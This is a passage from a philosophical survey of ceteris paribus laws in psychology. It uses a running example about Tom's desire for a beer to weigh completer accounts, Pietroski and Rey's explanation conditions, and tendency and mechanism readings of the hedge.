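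Suppose an old injury has left Tom with an unusual brain state that realizes his desire for a beer. He thinks about beer, asks his flatmate to bring him one, and is disappointed when she refuses. But this state is not connected to the systems that start him walking, and nothing could connect it to them without turning it into a different state. On the simple proposal, Tom's case makes the belief-desire law false for everyone.

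Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, points out that this failure differs from the stroke. The stroke removes a condition that is usually present. When a realizer has no completer, the prediction fails every time, so we cannot say that other things happened not to be equal. Schiffer also mentioned neurophysiological evidence of cognitive failures that mental states do not seem to explain, so the possibility may be less far-fetched than Tom's injury makes it look.

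Appealing to probabilities, by saying that wanting a beer gives a person a high chance of trying to get one, would not obviously help. Schiffer replied that the realizers of A share no single chance of producing B, because each has its own physical structure.

On Schiffer's view, as Fischer Servi reports it, everyday generalizations about belief and desire express what we expect of people and are useful even though they don't state truths. Cognitive science is more ambitious, but its generalizations describe mechanisms, which are like programs. A program is neither true nor false. It either runs as it should or something prevents it, and "other things being equal" covers whatever might stop it. Descriptions of programs are general, explain how things come about, and allow predictions, so people easily mistake them for laws.

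Fischer Servi sympathizes with this view but finds a gap in it. Even if a program is neither true nor false, the statement that Tom's brain runs a certain program seems to be true or false. If it is true of Tom and of other people, then "people's brains run a program that takes wants and beliefs and produces attempts, unless something prevents it" looks very much like a hedged law, and Schiffer would need a reason not to call it true. His objection to the simple proposal doesn't depend on this, though, and Fodor accepted that objection.

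### Fodor's amendment

Fodor's reply was that what counts as a realizer is closely connected with which laws have to hold. A brain state that did none of the things that wanting a beer usually does would not be a realizer of wanting a beer. Tom's unusual state qualifies only because it leads him to think about beer, ask for it and be disappointed without it. Fodor therefore proposed that a hedged law connecting A with B is true if every realizer of A meets one of two conditions:

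- it has a completer for B, or
- it has completers for many other laws about A.

Under this amended condition, Tom's injury no longer refutes the belief-desire law. His brain state has no completer for walking to the refrigerator, but it has completers for many other laws about wanting beer. The idea resembles the looser version of Lewis's definitions, on which a state can count as a desire if it makes most of the platitudes about desire true. Fodor applied the idea to physical realizers to protect a law from being refuted by a realizer that fails to obey it.

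In 1992, Peter Mott showed that the amendment counts far too many generalizations as laws. His example was that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal. Mott thought that many and probably all realizers of thirst lack a completer for eating salt. But each of them has completers for many genuine laws about thirst, such as the law that thirsty people drink. Each realizer therefore passes the second test, and the amendment counts the generalization about salt as a law.

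The example generalizes. If a physical state must play most of the role of thirst to count as a realizer of thirst, every realizer passes the second test automatically, whatever result we write into the law. The requirement that made the amendment plausible therefore also makes it empty, since "thirsty people refuse water" would be true for the same reason as "thirsty people drink".

Arnold Silverberg suggested a repair in 1996. As Earman and Roberts state it, a realizer with no completer for B must still have completers for sufficiently many other laws about A. In addition, sufficiently many other realizers of A must have completers for B. The belief-desire law passes if Tom's injury is unusual and most people's brains can take them to the refrigerator. The law about salt fails if few or no realizers of thirst have completers for eating salt.

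It isn't clear, however, that implausible generalizations such as "ceteris paribus, thirsty people try to eat salt" lack completers. If a thirsty person firmly believes that salt relieves thirst, has some at hand, and has nothing against eating it, her thirst and these further conditions together could guarantee that she tries to eat the salt. The thirst alone wouldn't guarantee this, and neither would the further conditions without the thirst, so those conditions would be a completer by Fodor's definition. Hardly anyone believes that salt relieves thirst, but the definition doesn't require completers to be common. One could restrict completers to normal conditions, but then "normal" would need explaining, just as the hedge did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have found the same defect in completer accounts generally, which admit laws whose antecedent and consequent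 are unrelated.

Mott had a further argument, meant to show that even the simple proposal leads to contradiction. It can run as follows with Tom's promise:

1. Other things being equal, people who want a beer and think the best way to get one is to walk to the refrigerator try to walk there.
2. Other things being equal, people who have this want and this belief, but want even more to keep a promise not to drink, do not try to walk there.

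Both seem true. If the first is true, then on the simple proposal every realizer of the want and the belief has a completer for trying to walk. A brain state that realizes the want, the belief and the stronger desire together also realizes the want and the belief, so it has a completer for trying to walk as well. The simple proposal then makes a third generalization true, that other things being equal, people who want even more to keep their promise try to walk to the refrigerator. This contradicts the second.

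Fischer Servi doubts two assumptions behind Mott's argument. The first is that some further mental state can always override a psychological law. She suggests that only physical causes could stop a newborn baby who wants milk from searching for the breast. That may be so, but the argument needs only one law that a mental state can override, and the belief-desire law is one. The second assumption is that whatever realizes a combined state also realizes its parts. She considers two children who want to go on building with blocks. One also wants to sleep, the other loves to see towers fall, and either may kick the tower down. If the two conflicts play the same functional role, she suggests, the brain state of the child who loves to see towers fall might also realize the other child's conflict, without realizing any desire to sleep. She admits that this proves nothing, and it is hard to accept,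 since a child who wants both to build and to sleep wants to sleep.

### Truth and membership

Fischer Servi has a better defence of Fodor against the salt example. Fodor assumed a network of laws about each mental state. He gave conditions for when a hedged member of the network is true, but did not try to say what makes a statement a law. That might involve its explanatory power, repeated confirmation and connections with other well-founded claims. No one would admit "thirsty people eat salt" to the network on these grounds, so the question of whether it meets Fodor's truth condition does not arise.

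This deals with the salt example but has a serious drawback. Every realizer of A passes the second test automatically, so every member of the network is true, and whether the belief-desire generalization is a true law depends only on whether it belongs to the network. Schiffer denies that psychology has any such network. Fodor's conditions cannot settle that dispute because they assume that one exists.

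It is also unclear what Fodor could have said about membership. Loewer distinguishes two ways of holding that psychology is independent of physics. On the modest view, psychologists have their own concepts and evidence, but the laws of physics ultimately determine which psychological generalizations are laws. On the stronger view, some laws exist over and above those of physics, even though everything that happens obeys physics. Loewer attributes the stronger view to Fodor and finds it immensely implausible. Fodor himself wrote in 1997 that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". On the stronger view, a physicist who knew every completer would know how each instance of a psychological generalization comes about, but not whether the generalization was a law.

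Warfield (1993), in *Folk psychological ceteris paribus laws?*, and Silverberg both objected that the word "many" is vague, as Fischer Servi reports. Silverberg complained that "sufficiently many" is no clearer than "other things being equal", though his own repair seems to need the phrase twice. Earman and Roberts share the worry. Fischer Servi replies that functional psychology doesn't have to be as precise as the physical sciences, and she is right that a vague truth condition can still be useful. But it is hard to know even which realizers to count. If every physically possible realizer of wanting a beer matters, including those in creatures that will never exist, nobody has any idea what proportion have completers.

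Even a precise number of realizers would leave out how often completers are actually present, which matters for prediction. Suppose that every realizer of wanting a beer had a completer, but that the completers required a rare combination of brain chemistry. The law would then be true under the simple proposal, but its predictions would nearly always fail. Earman and Roberts raise this objection against a similar account by the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman. They borrow Fodor and Silverberg's idea that a hedged law has to hold in "most" cases, but they apply it to the cases scientists intend the law to cover rather than to realizers. Severe brain damage is not among the intended applications of a psychological law, so Tom's stroke doesn't count against the law. This version gives up Fodor's attempt to ground every instance in completers, but it is much closer to what Tom's neighbours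 need to predict what he will do.

Fodor's theory of mental content also depends on hedged laws, as Wallis points out in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Psychological Explanations* (1994). The theory says, roughly, that a thought is about beer because a law connects beer with thoughts of that type. But cider in a beer glass can also cause such thoughts, so the theory must explain why they are about beer rather than beer-or-cider. This is known as the disjunction problem. Wallis argues that the completer analysis neither supports Fodor's theory of content nor solves the problems about hedges that Hempel and Ronald Giere had raised. If he is right, Fodor lacks an account of both the laws that connect beliefs with actions and the laws that give beliefs their content.

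### Oedipus and the price of an exception

Fodor later relied on the hedge to excuse a very different kind of failure. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother and believed that he could avoid it, but he married Jocasta, who was his mother. Philosophers call such cases Frege cases, after Gottlob Frege, who asked how two names for one thing can differ in what they tell us. In a more ordinary case, Tom wants not to drink his flatmate's last beer and believes that he can avoid it, but he drinks it because he thinks the bottle is his own.

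Whether these are counterinstances depends on how psychology describes beliefs and desires. In a narrow psychology, wanting to marry Jocasta and wanting to marry one's mother are different desires, because Oedipus thinks of the same woman in two ways. His behaviour is then not a counterinstance, since he did try to avoid marrying anyone he thought of as his mother. In a broad psychology, a thought's content depends only on what it is about. Jocasta is his mother, so Oedipus wanted not to marry her and believed he could avoid it, yet he didn't try to avoid it. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, say that most theorists took this as a reason to reject broad psychology. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor proposed to keep it and to treat Oedipus as the kind of exception the hedge already allows.

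Aydede and Robbins object that exceptions must not be too easy to claim. If a psychologist may call any awkward case an exception, "Fs cause Gs, other things being equal" becomes "Fs cause Gs unless they don't", a danger Fodor had noticed himself. They suggest that one might allow exceptions only where they are fairly rare and involve some sort of pathology. A stroke meets that standard, but Oedipus's case does not, because he was not ill, and neither do mistakes like Tom's with the bottle, because they happen all the time.

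Fodor did offer an argument for excusing Oedipus. He held that agents are normally in equilibrium with the facts on which they act, so that having all the relevant information, even all the information God has, would not normally make them act differently. Oedipus would have acted differently, so he was not in equilibrium, and Fodor thought that any psychology, broad or narrow, has to treat such people as aberrations. Aydede and Robbins reply that everything turns on the word "normally", and consider three readings:

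- The principle may be statistical. On most occasions, people would not act differently if they knew more. This is plausibly true, but it is also true of Oedipus, who on their telling went wrong on only two occasions, when he killed his father and when he married his mother.
- It may say what it takes to be a normal agent at all. Oedipus then falls outside psychology altogether. But the play moves us because he has the same psychology as we do.
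- It may say what it takes to be a normal agent on a particular occasion. This excludes Oedipus on just the two occasions when he went wrong. But unless there is an independent argument for the principle, it excuses him only because he is a Frege case.

Fodor argued for the principle from three premises. First, people cannot choose one thing over another without believing that they would still prefer it if they knew all the facts. Second, an action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true. Third, no psychology of belief and desire can treat the normal success of rational actions as an accident. Aydede and Robbins answer that the first premise is false, since people can choose without any view about what they would prefer if they knew everything, and they think it is false even when restricted to rational choice. They also deny that the conclusion follows. In their view,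 rational people mostly succeed because they tend to have good grounds for their beliefs, and beliefs with good grounds tend to be true. A narrow psychology can include this explanation and also cover cases where people fail, and Aydede and Robbins count this wider coverage in its favour.

Fodor's aim in the book was only to show that psychological laws might be broad, so he didn't need to prove that Oedipus was an exception. But he did need a reason beyond convenience for treating him as one, and Aydede and Robbins seem right about this. Fodor had said that exceptions to the laws of a special science are typically inexplicable in that science's own terms. But anyone can explain in psychological terms why Oedipus married his mother, by saying that he didn't know who she was. This explanation is hard to state only in a broad psychology, where the belief that Jocasta is his mother has the same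 content as the belief that Jocasta is Jocasta, which Oedipus never doubted.

Completers don't help decide the matter. If Oedipus had known who Jocasta was, and nothing else had interfered, he would have tried to avoid marrying her. So the realizer of his desire may well have had a completer, and on the simple proposal his case is as harmless to the law as Tom's stroke. The proposal counts a failure as an exception whenever some added condition would have produced the predicted result. There is such a condition for a stroke, for Oedipus's ignorance, and for many failures that ought to make a psychologist give up the generalization.

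## Pietroski and Rey's demand that every exception be explained

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a different test in *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995). On the simple completer proposal, Tom's staying on the sofa doesn't count against the law if some added condition would have made him get up. Pietroski and Rey asked why he actually stayed there. In their view, anyone who says that people try to get what they want, other things being equal, is committed to there being an explanation for each failure to do so, and the failure can't be the only evidence for the explanation.

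Pietroski and Rey compared hedging a law to writing a cheque, which is a promise to pay without counting out the money. Someone who hedges a law promises that each counterinstance has an explanation that does not depend on the law, but she doesn't list the interferers. "If the promise cannot be kept the cheque was no good to begin with," they wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The explanation can come after the failure, and each failure can have a different one. As with completers, nobody has to finish the list of interferers.

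They also answered Davidson, who had argued that psychology has no laws because it is not a closed system. On their view, a hedged law describes what happens in a system considered as if it were closed. A psychologist considers Tom's wants and beliefs as though nothing else affected what he does, and whenever he doesn't act as the law predicts, she must explain why by citing factors she ignored. Pietroski's later chapter *Other Things Being Equal* puts this in terms of idealization and traces apparent exceptions to real interfering factors that the law leaves out.

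Pietroski and Rey thought that anyone who denies that the special sciences have laws faces a dilemma, which Earman and Roberts quote. Biologists and economists seem to explain things by citing laws, such as the law of supply and demand. Someone who denies that there are such laws must either show that these scientists don't really explain things this way and say how they do it without laws, or deny that they ever explain anything well.

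### The three conditions

Pietroski and Rey offered three conditions which, if met, would make a hedged law true without being vacuous. For a law of the form "other things being equal, A leads to B", they come to this:

1. **Vocabulary.** A and B are properties of a kind that laws can mention.
2. **Explanation.** Whenever A occurs without B, a further fact explains why B did not occur, either alone or together with the law, and this fact also explains something independent of B's absence.
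3. **Use.** In at least one actual case, either A and the law together explain why B occurred, or an independent fact explains why it did not.

The vocabulary condition excludes properties like being "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. It may also exclude properties that involve a particular person or place, such as being in Tom's kitchen.

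The explanation condition is meant to exclude ad hoc excuses by requiring the interfering factor to be explanatorily independent of the failure. A fact x is explanatorily independent of a fact y if x explains some other fact z that is neither a logical or analytic consequence of y nor causally dependent on y. The interfering factor must therefore explain something besides the failure and its consequences.

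The phrase "together with the law" is there because some interferers explain a deviation only if we know what would have happened without them. Neptune's pull, for example, explains Uranus's position only together with the laws that describe how Uranus would otherwise have moved.

The use condition excludes a law that never applies to anything. If nobody had ever wanted a beer, the belief-desire law for beer would have no failures, so it would trivially meet the demand that every failure be explained. A law can still meet the use condition without ever succeeding, because one suitably explained failure is enough.

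The motion of Mercury shows how the promise can fail. Planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, but Mercury's ellipse slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning, and some nineteenth-century astronomers attributed the rest to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Vulcan would have been an independent explanation, because it should also have appeared at times as a spot crossing the sun. Nobody found it, and general relativity later explained the rest of the turning without any interfering body.

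### Tom's two evenings

On Monday, Tom wants a beer and believes that walking to the refrigerator is the best way to get one. The telephone rings, he talks for an hour, and he forgets about the beer. His flatmate hears the ringing through the wall.

The call explains both why Tom made no attempt to reach the refrigerator and why the flatmate heard a ring. Her hearing the ring doesn't follow from Tom's staying on the sofa, nor does it depend causally on his staying there, since she would have heard the same ring if he had ignored it and gone to the kitchen. The call is therefore explanatorily independent of the failure, so the hedged law meets Pietroski and Rey's demand in this case.

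On Tuesday, he has the same want and belief, and again he stays put. Nobody telephones, he is in good health, and he has made no promises. His flatmate says he must have a hidden reluctance to drink, but her only evidence is that he didn't get up.

The flatmate can offer only two other facts that the reluctance might explain. One is that nobody saw Tom trying to reach the refrigerator, which follows logically from his not having tried. The other is that the beer was still there on Wednesday morning, which was a result of his not fetching it. The definition of independence excludes both facts, so she has not kept the promise.

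The flatmate's explanation fails because she knows of nothing else that Tom's reluctance explains, not because reluctance is mental or hidden. If Tom had asked his doctor last week how to cut down on drinking, the reluctance would explain that too, and it would be as good an explanation of Tuesday as the telephone call. Tuesday doesn't refute the law either, because the definition concerns what a fact explains, whether or not anyone has noticed. Tom's reluctance may be real and have effects that his flatmate hasn't discovered, but until she discovers some, she isn't entitled to use it to defend the law. If Tuesday's failure really had no independent explanation, however, the law would not meet the conditions, however well it worked on other evenings.

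The proposal also handles the case that Schiffer used against Fodor, in which a brain state realizes a want but nothing could make it lead to action. Tom's old injury explains both why his want never leads him to walk and why a scar shows on his brain scan. The proposal handles Oedipus just as easily, because his ignorance of who Jocasta was explains both why he married her and why he went looking for his father's killer. Aydede and Robbins, who wanted exceptions to be rare and pathological, would find this too permissive.

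### Spheres that conduct electricity

Earman and Roberts reply with an absurd law that meets all three conditions: other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity.

A copper ball conducts electricity, so it is not an exception to the generalization that, ceteris paribus, spheres conduct electricity. A rubber ball is an exception, but its molecular structure explains why it doesn't conduct. The same structure explains some of the ball's thermodynamic properties, such as how much heat is needed to warm it by one degree. These properties don't follow from its failure to conduct, so the structure is an independent explanation. Every other sphere that fails to conduct will have a similar explanation. Being spherical and conducting electricity are respectable physical properties, which satisfies the vocabulary condition, and a single rubber ball satisfies the use condition.

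The molecular structure would explain the failure just as well if the ball were a cube. In general, "other things being equal, A leads to B" is true under these conditions if something unrelated to A can explain each absence of B. The conditions require the exceptions to have explanations, but they don't require A to have anything to do with B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the example of the law about spheres can be read as showing that the connection is accidental, and not only as showing that the law is vacuous. An example from Lange shows that a generalization can be accidental without being vacuous. In the eighteenth-century British navy, he writes, only aristocrats were commissioned officers, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown particular gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". We understand this hedge, as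 we do the one about chemical compounds, but the generalization describes one navy in one century, and nobody would call it a law of nature. Similarly, "spheres conduct electricity unless they are made of rubber, glass or something like that" is informative about spheres, but it doesn't imply that being spherical has any part in making them conduct.

Pietroski and Rey could therefore retreat to the claim that their conditions only save hedged sentences from emptiness, and that something else determines which of them are laws. That would answer the critic who says that "other things being equal" means "unless it doesn't", but it would not show that belief-desire generalizations are laws, as an intentional realist wants.

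### How little the conditions require

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schurz proved in 2001 that hedged laws of Pietroski and Rey's kind are almost vacuous, though not completely so.

1. Choose any A and B that satisfy the vocabulary condition, where A by itself guarantees neither B nor the absence of B. (If A guaranteed B, the law would need no hedge. If A guaranteed the absence of B, then A itself would explain the failures, but the explanation condition requires a further fact.)
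2. When A occurs with B, the explanation condition requires nothing more.
3. When A occurs without B, it requires a further fact C that explains B's absence. Schurz takes this to mean that there is a strict law: everything that is both A and C lacks B.
4. Now suppose that whenever B occurs or fails to occur, it has a deterministic cause that someone could identify independently. Then there is a suitable C for every failure, whatever A may be.
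5. One such failure is also enough to satisfy the use condition.

So if outcomes like B have identifiable deterministic causes, the hedged law is true whatever A is. The argument also works if we swap B with its absence. "Other things being equal, spheres do not conduct electricity" then passes too, because the structure of copper explains why copper spheres are exceptions.

In the encyclopedia's statement of the full result, the hedged law is equivalent to the claim that in every case of A, some further condition C holds, and A and C together either strictly guarantee B or strictly guarantee its absence. For the belief-desire law, this means that whenever someone has the want and the belief, some further condition determines whether she tries. A neighbour who learned this would have no more reason to expect Tom in the kitchen than on the sofa.

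Such a law is "almost" rather than completely vacuous because it would be false if some failures had no cause. Suppose someone claims that radium atoms decay within 1,600 years, other things being equal. About half of them don't, and on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics no independent factor explains why one atom decays and its neighbour doesn't, so the claim fails the explanation condition.

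Schurz therefore objects that the proposal is both too weak, because it establishes no connection between A and B, and too strong, because it presupposes determinism, which does not hold for random processes. Earman and Roberts present the three conditions as sufficient for a hedged law to be non-vacuously true, and the law about spheres is a counterexample to that claim. Chance is an objection only if the conditions are also necessary. If they are merely sufficient, a law with some chance exceptions could still be a law for another reason, but a realist would need to find that reason in case a few of Tom's failures to get up depend on chance events in his brain.

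### Kangaroos and charged particles

Schurz's example is the generalization that, other things being equal, a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo. Tom looks to his right and sees a bookcase. The bookcase explains why he doesn't see a kangaroo, and it also explains a shadow on the wall. Whenever people look to the right and see no kangaroo, something similar explains what they see instead.

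The philosopher James Woodward used the example of a supposed law that, other things being equal, all charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared, where n can be any number. Suppose n is 10 and an electron accelerates at 3. The total force on the electron, divided by its mass, explains why its acceleration is 3 and therefore why it isn't 10. The electric field responsible for the force also moves other particles nearby, so the explanation is independent of this electron's failure to accelerate at 10. The same reasoning works if n is 20. Both laws then count as true on Pietroski and Rey's account, although no particle can accelerate at both rates at once, and a physicist could not use them to predict how the next electron will accelerate.

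Woodward's example also applies to Fodor's and Hausman's accounts. For any chosen acceleration, a field of the right strength would complete the law that charged particles accelerate at that rate. Pietroski and Rey require an explanation of each failure instead of a completing condition, but the same law meets their requirement.

### A rival to the belief-desire law

The same procedure works on the generalization that, other things being equal, anyone who wants a beer and believes it is in the refrigerator goes to the garden.

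Suppose that Tom wants a beer and believes it is in the refrigerator, but stays on the sofa because the telephone rings. The call explains equally well why he did not go to the kitchen and why he did not go to the garden. It is also equally independent in both cases, since his flatmate heard it. The call therefore explains the exception to the belief-desire law, but also the exception to a rival law that people in Tom's position go to the garden.

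On most evenings, Tom goes to the kitchen, and the defender of the garden law has to explain why. She might cite his belief that the refrigerator is in the kitchen, a further fact about him that also explains where he puts the milk. A critic could object that the belief explains his movements only together with his desire for a beer, while the explanation condition allows an interfering fact to be combined only with the garden law itself. But the defender can instead cite the nerve signals to Tom's legs that sent him towards the kitchen. These signals also explain the readings on electrodes attached to his calves. If all such movements have physical causes of this kind, every evening on which Tom avoids the garden has an independent explanation.

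The garden law mentions no particular garden, so it passes the vocabulary condition's ban on particular places. Gardens may not be the business of psychology, but neither are refrigerators, and we can restate the rival without either: whoever wants q and believes that a is the best means to q refrains from trying to do a, other things being equal. This uses the same vocabulary as the belief-desire law, with "refrains from" added, so a condition on vocabulary can hardly exclude it and admit the original.

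The use condition does no better, because the telephone call satisfies it. We could strengthen the condition by removing the second alternative, so that the want, the belief and the law together have to explain a success in at least one case. Some people do keep a beer refrigerator in the garden and go there when they want a beer. The garden law doesn't seem to help explain why they go there, because their belief about where the refrigerator is explains it. But saying this already assumes that the garden law is not the sort of generalization that explains anything. Pietroski and Rey took the notion of scientific explanation for granted, and the strengthened condition would rely almost entirely on that notion to exclude the garden law.

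### Requiring relevance

The obvious repair is to require that A be relevant to B. Earman and Roberts see no other way to save the proposal, but they don't think it works. The account is circular if we can explain relevance only by saying which hedged laws hold. They also dislike leaving relevance unexplained, because they think we understand this sort of relevance through our notion of a law.

Woodward's work on causation suggests a way out of the circle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his approach, an intervention sets one factor to a new value and disconnects it from its usual causes, so that other things change only if they depend on that factor. A is causally relevant to B if an intervention on A would change B. Pressing a rubber ball into a cube doesn't make it conduct electricity, so its shape is irrelevant. If Tom's desire for a beer were removed, and nothing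 else changed except as a result, he would no longer get up, so the desire is relevant. This definition relies on the idea of a cause but doesn't mention hedged laws, though it will still look circular to anyone who thinks causes have to be understood through laws.

Unfortunately, causal relevance excludes the spheres but not all the other examples. A particle of charge q and mass m in an electric field of strength E accelerates at

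a = qE/m,

if no other force acts on it. Choose a field of strength E = mn/q and the particle accelerates at exactly n. Take away its charge, and it stops accelerating. Being charged is therefore causally relevant, in some field, to accelerating at n, for any n above zero. Looking to the right is likewise relevant to seeing a kangaroo if one happens to be standing there. And in a house where the refrigerator is in the garden, wanting a beer is relevant to going to the garden.

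Which laws qualify depends on the range of circumstances in which A has to make a difference. Requiring a difference in only some circumstances admits the absurd laws. Requiring one in all circumstances excludes them, but it also excludes the belief-desire law, since after his stroke Tom would stay on the sofa with or without the want. Schurz drew a related distinction in *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014). Taken literally, "all others being equal" makes a claim about every value of the remaining factors, while "all others being right" claims only that the generalization holds for some values. He concluded that the two differ crucially in how far evidence can confirm them and in how lawlike they are. The belief-desire law has a hedge of the "being right" sort.

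Strevens finds a similar weakness in the claim that some causal mechanism links A to B, because some contraption would link almost any A and B. He avoids it by tying each hedge to a particular mechanism that the people using the law have in mind. For the belief-desire law, the mechanism would be whatever ordinarily leads from wants and beliefs to attempts. A garden law about that mechanism would be false, because the mechanism takes Tom to wherever he thinks the beer is. A drawback is that people may not know everything the hedge excludes, since what it excludes depends on how the mechanism works.

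*Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* reports that Woodward went further, arguing that causal claims can be scientifically legitimate without being laws and without a hedge. If he is right, relevance replaces the hedged law more than it repairs it. An intentional realist who accepted this would have to take the first horn of Pietroski and Rey's dilemma and say how psychology can explain without laws.

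A further repair would limit how often a law may fail. In a house with its refrigerator in the kitchen, the garden law fails almost every time someone wants a beer, while the belief-desire law fails now and then. This difference doesn't matter under Pietroski and Rey's conditions, which allow any number of failures if each has its own explanation.

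## Hedges read as tendencies, mechanisms or normal cases

Fodor, Pietroski and Rey all kept the claim that wanting leads to trying, and looked for a way to excuse the failures. John Stuart Mill had proposed changing this kind of claim instead. In an 1836 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered the supposed law that all heavy bodies fall to the ground, to which a balloon seems to be an exception. Mill answered that the real law is that all heavy bodies *tend* to fall. The balloon has this tendency too, and it rises only because the air pushes it up harder than its weight pulls it down. On his view, two laws apply to the balloon and jointly determine what it does, so neither has an exception.

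### Tendencies

Treated in Mill's way, the belief-desire law becomes:

Everyone who wants q and believes that doing a is the best means to q has a tendency to try to do a.

When Tom stays on the sofa to keep his promise, he still has a tendency to go for the beer, but a stronger tendency opposes it. The law no longer contains "other things being equal", so one person who had the want and the belief but lacked the tendency would make it false.

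Mill's own subject was economics, which he said treats people as if they cared only about wealth, though he added that no economist was ever absurd enough to believe this. The economist studies one cause at a time and then combines the results. Nancy Cartwright later asked why this should work, and argued that we can learn about a magnet in a cluttered workshop from its behavior in an empty laboratory only if it has the same fixed capacity in both places. Similarly, we can learn about Tom's other evenings from one when he wants nothing but a beer only if that want contributes the same thing to his behavior each time.

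Lipton takes some hedged laws to attribute stable dispositions. A disposition can be present without showing, as when a flexible ruler lies flat on a desk. This seems to give the law content without a list of what could interfere. For example, someone who states the gravitational force between two masses has made a definite claim, even if she doesn't know what other forces are acting on them.

But Lipton also raises a serious objection, which he calls "Hume's revenge". Saying that a glass is fragile means, roughly, that it would break if dropped. Fragile glasses sometimes land on carpets without breaking, so we have to add "other things being equal". Similarly, if Tom's tendency to get a beer just means that he would try to get one, other things being equal, then the hedge has only moved from the law into the meaning of "tendency".

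Lipton replies that we can refer to a disposition without being able to say when it will show. People could refer to gold long before anyone knew its atomic structure, because they could point to samples, and the nature of the samples determined what else was gold. He suggests that words for dispositions work the same way. For Tom, this requires that the familiar cases of people acting on their wants share some underlying disposition that the word refers to.

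Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, avoids the circle differently, by holding that a physical system fully shows its disposition when it is isolated, with no other factors present, whether or not they would interfere. This condition doesn't mention interference, so it doesn't bring back the hedge. Hüttemann defends it only for fundamental physics, and it is hard to see how it could apply to Tom. A hydrogen atom is still a hydrogen atom when isolated, but if Davidson is right that nobody has a belief by itself, removing all of Tom's other beliefs and wants would leave nobody who could want a beer.

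### Do desires combine as forces do?

Earman and Roberts doubt that tendencies explain what actually happens, since a tendency can be present while something else determines the outcome. Hüttemann's answer is that physics has laws of composition, which specify how several dispositions combine. A molecule of carbon monoxide, for example, vibrates and rotates at once. Physicists write down an expression for the energy of each motion as if it occurred alone, and add them:

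H = H(rotation) + H(vibration)

Physicists calculate the molecule's actual energy levels from the sum. Neither motion ever appears on its own, but each makes a definite contribution. When the parts of a system interact, as the ions in a crystal do, physicists add further terms for the interactions.

To explain Tom's evening in this way, a psychologist would need a rule for deriving what he tries to do from his separate wants. Wants do not combine exactly as forces do. A ball that is pulled north and east moves north-east, but a man who wants a beer and wants to keep his promise doesn't do something in between. A rule could allow for this difference by adding up the considerations in favour of each option and selecting the option with the highest total, as expected utility theory does. But such a rule has no term for a ringing telephone or a stroke, and people's choices depart from it even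 when nothing of that kind happens. Hüttemann himself thinks that strict laws of composition are probably lacking outside fundamental physics, although local rules of thumb could sometimes serve the same purpose.

Rupert accepts that the psychological law of composition sometimes fails, and he uses this to explain the hedge. On his view, wanting q always produces the same psychological force, and so does believing that a is the best means to q. Together, these forces usually make a person try to do a. Tom's promise adds another force, so the law of composition gives a different result. During his stroke, the law itself fails. If it implies that Tom gets up but the laws of physics imply that his body stays where it is, the laws of physics determine what happens, because the physical law of composition holds with a stronger kind of necessity.

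This explains why a promise and a stroke are such different failures. It also means that the laws about single wants have no exceptions, while the law of composition, which combines them, does. But we still need to say when the law of composition holds, and that seems to require the same open-ended list of strokes, sedatives and falling ceilings. Rupert grants that he leaves the weaker kind of necessity unexplained, and says that explanation has to stop somewhere.

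It is also unclear whether a want always contributes the same force. Suppose the kitchen catches fire and Tom runs out of the house. His want for a beer may still pull him towards the refrigerator, only too weakly to matter, just as the balloon's weight still pulls it down with a force a physicist could measure. Or he may have stopped wanting a beer when he smelled smoke, in which case the law no longer applies to him. Or he may still want one but feel no pull towards the kitchen, in which case the tendency law is false. Deciding between these possibilities would require a way to measure the force of a want that is outweighed.

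### Soft laws

The burning house comes from an example by Terence Horgan and John Tienson, which Bedau repeats in *Supple Laws in Psychology and Biology*. In the example, a man wants a beer and believes there is one in the kitchen, but he doesn't want to miss the conversation, offend the speaker by leaving in mid-sentence, or drink in front of his mother-in-law. Horgan and Tienson call generalizations with exceptions of this kind soft laws. *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* sets out their distinction between soft, exceptionless and "quasi-exceptionless" generalizations. A quasi-exceptionless law of psychology would fail only when something outside psychology went wrong, such as a stroke. A soft law also fails for psychological reasons, and nobody can write all of these into the law.

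The single condition "and wants nothing else more" might cover both the mother-in-law and the fire. But it helps a neighbour predict what Tom will do only if she can tell beforehand which of his wants is stronger, and there seems to be no general rule for working that out in every situation he might be in.

Horgan and Tienson also held that applied physical laws describe an idealized world, while the laws of folk psychology describe the actual one. On this view, Tom beside his mother-in-law is not a disturbed version of an idealized Tom who has only one desire. *Horgan and Tienson on Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2000) argues that they made no persuasive case for this difference or for their claim that the two kinds of law differ in logical form.

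Bedau distinguishes two kinds of exception. If Tom stays because staying is more reasonable given everything he believes and wants, his staying is a "rule-proving" exception. The same deeper regularity, that people do what is most reasonable given their beliefs and desires, underlies both this exception and his usual trips to the kitchen. If he stays out of confusion or weakness of will, the exception is "rule-breaking".

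Bedau calls a law supple if people depart from it in enough of the situations where following it would defeat its purpose. So a man who walks into a burning kitchen for a beer conforms to the belief-desire law, but his behavior is evidence that the law is not supple. If everyone did this, people would obey the simple law more strictly than they do now, and we would think less of them as agents.

Bedau points out that the deeper regularity also needs a hedge, since people sometimes act unreasonably. "Most reasonable" is also too vague to predict when a rule-proving exception will occur. Bedau doubted that a fixed set of rules could do better, because the expert systems of the time, computer programs that followed rules supplied by human specialists, did badly outside narrow domains. He looked instead for a mechanism that could adapt to new situations and so produce both the usual behaviour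 and the sensible departures from it.

### The mechanism behind the law

Strevens ties the hedge to whatever mechanism ordinarily leads from wants and beliefs to attempts. If we call this mechanism M, the belief-desire law comes to this:

When the conditions for mechanism M to work are met, a person's desire for q and belief that doing a is the best means to q cause that person, through M, to try to do a.

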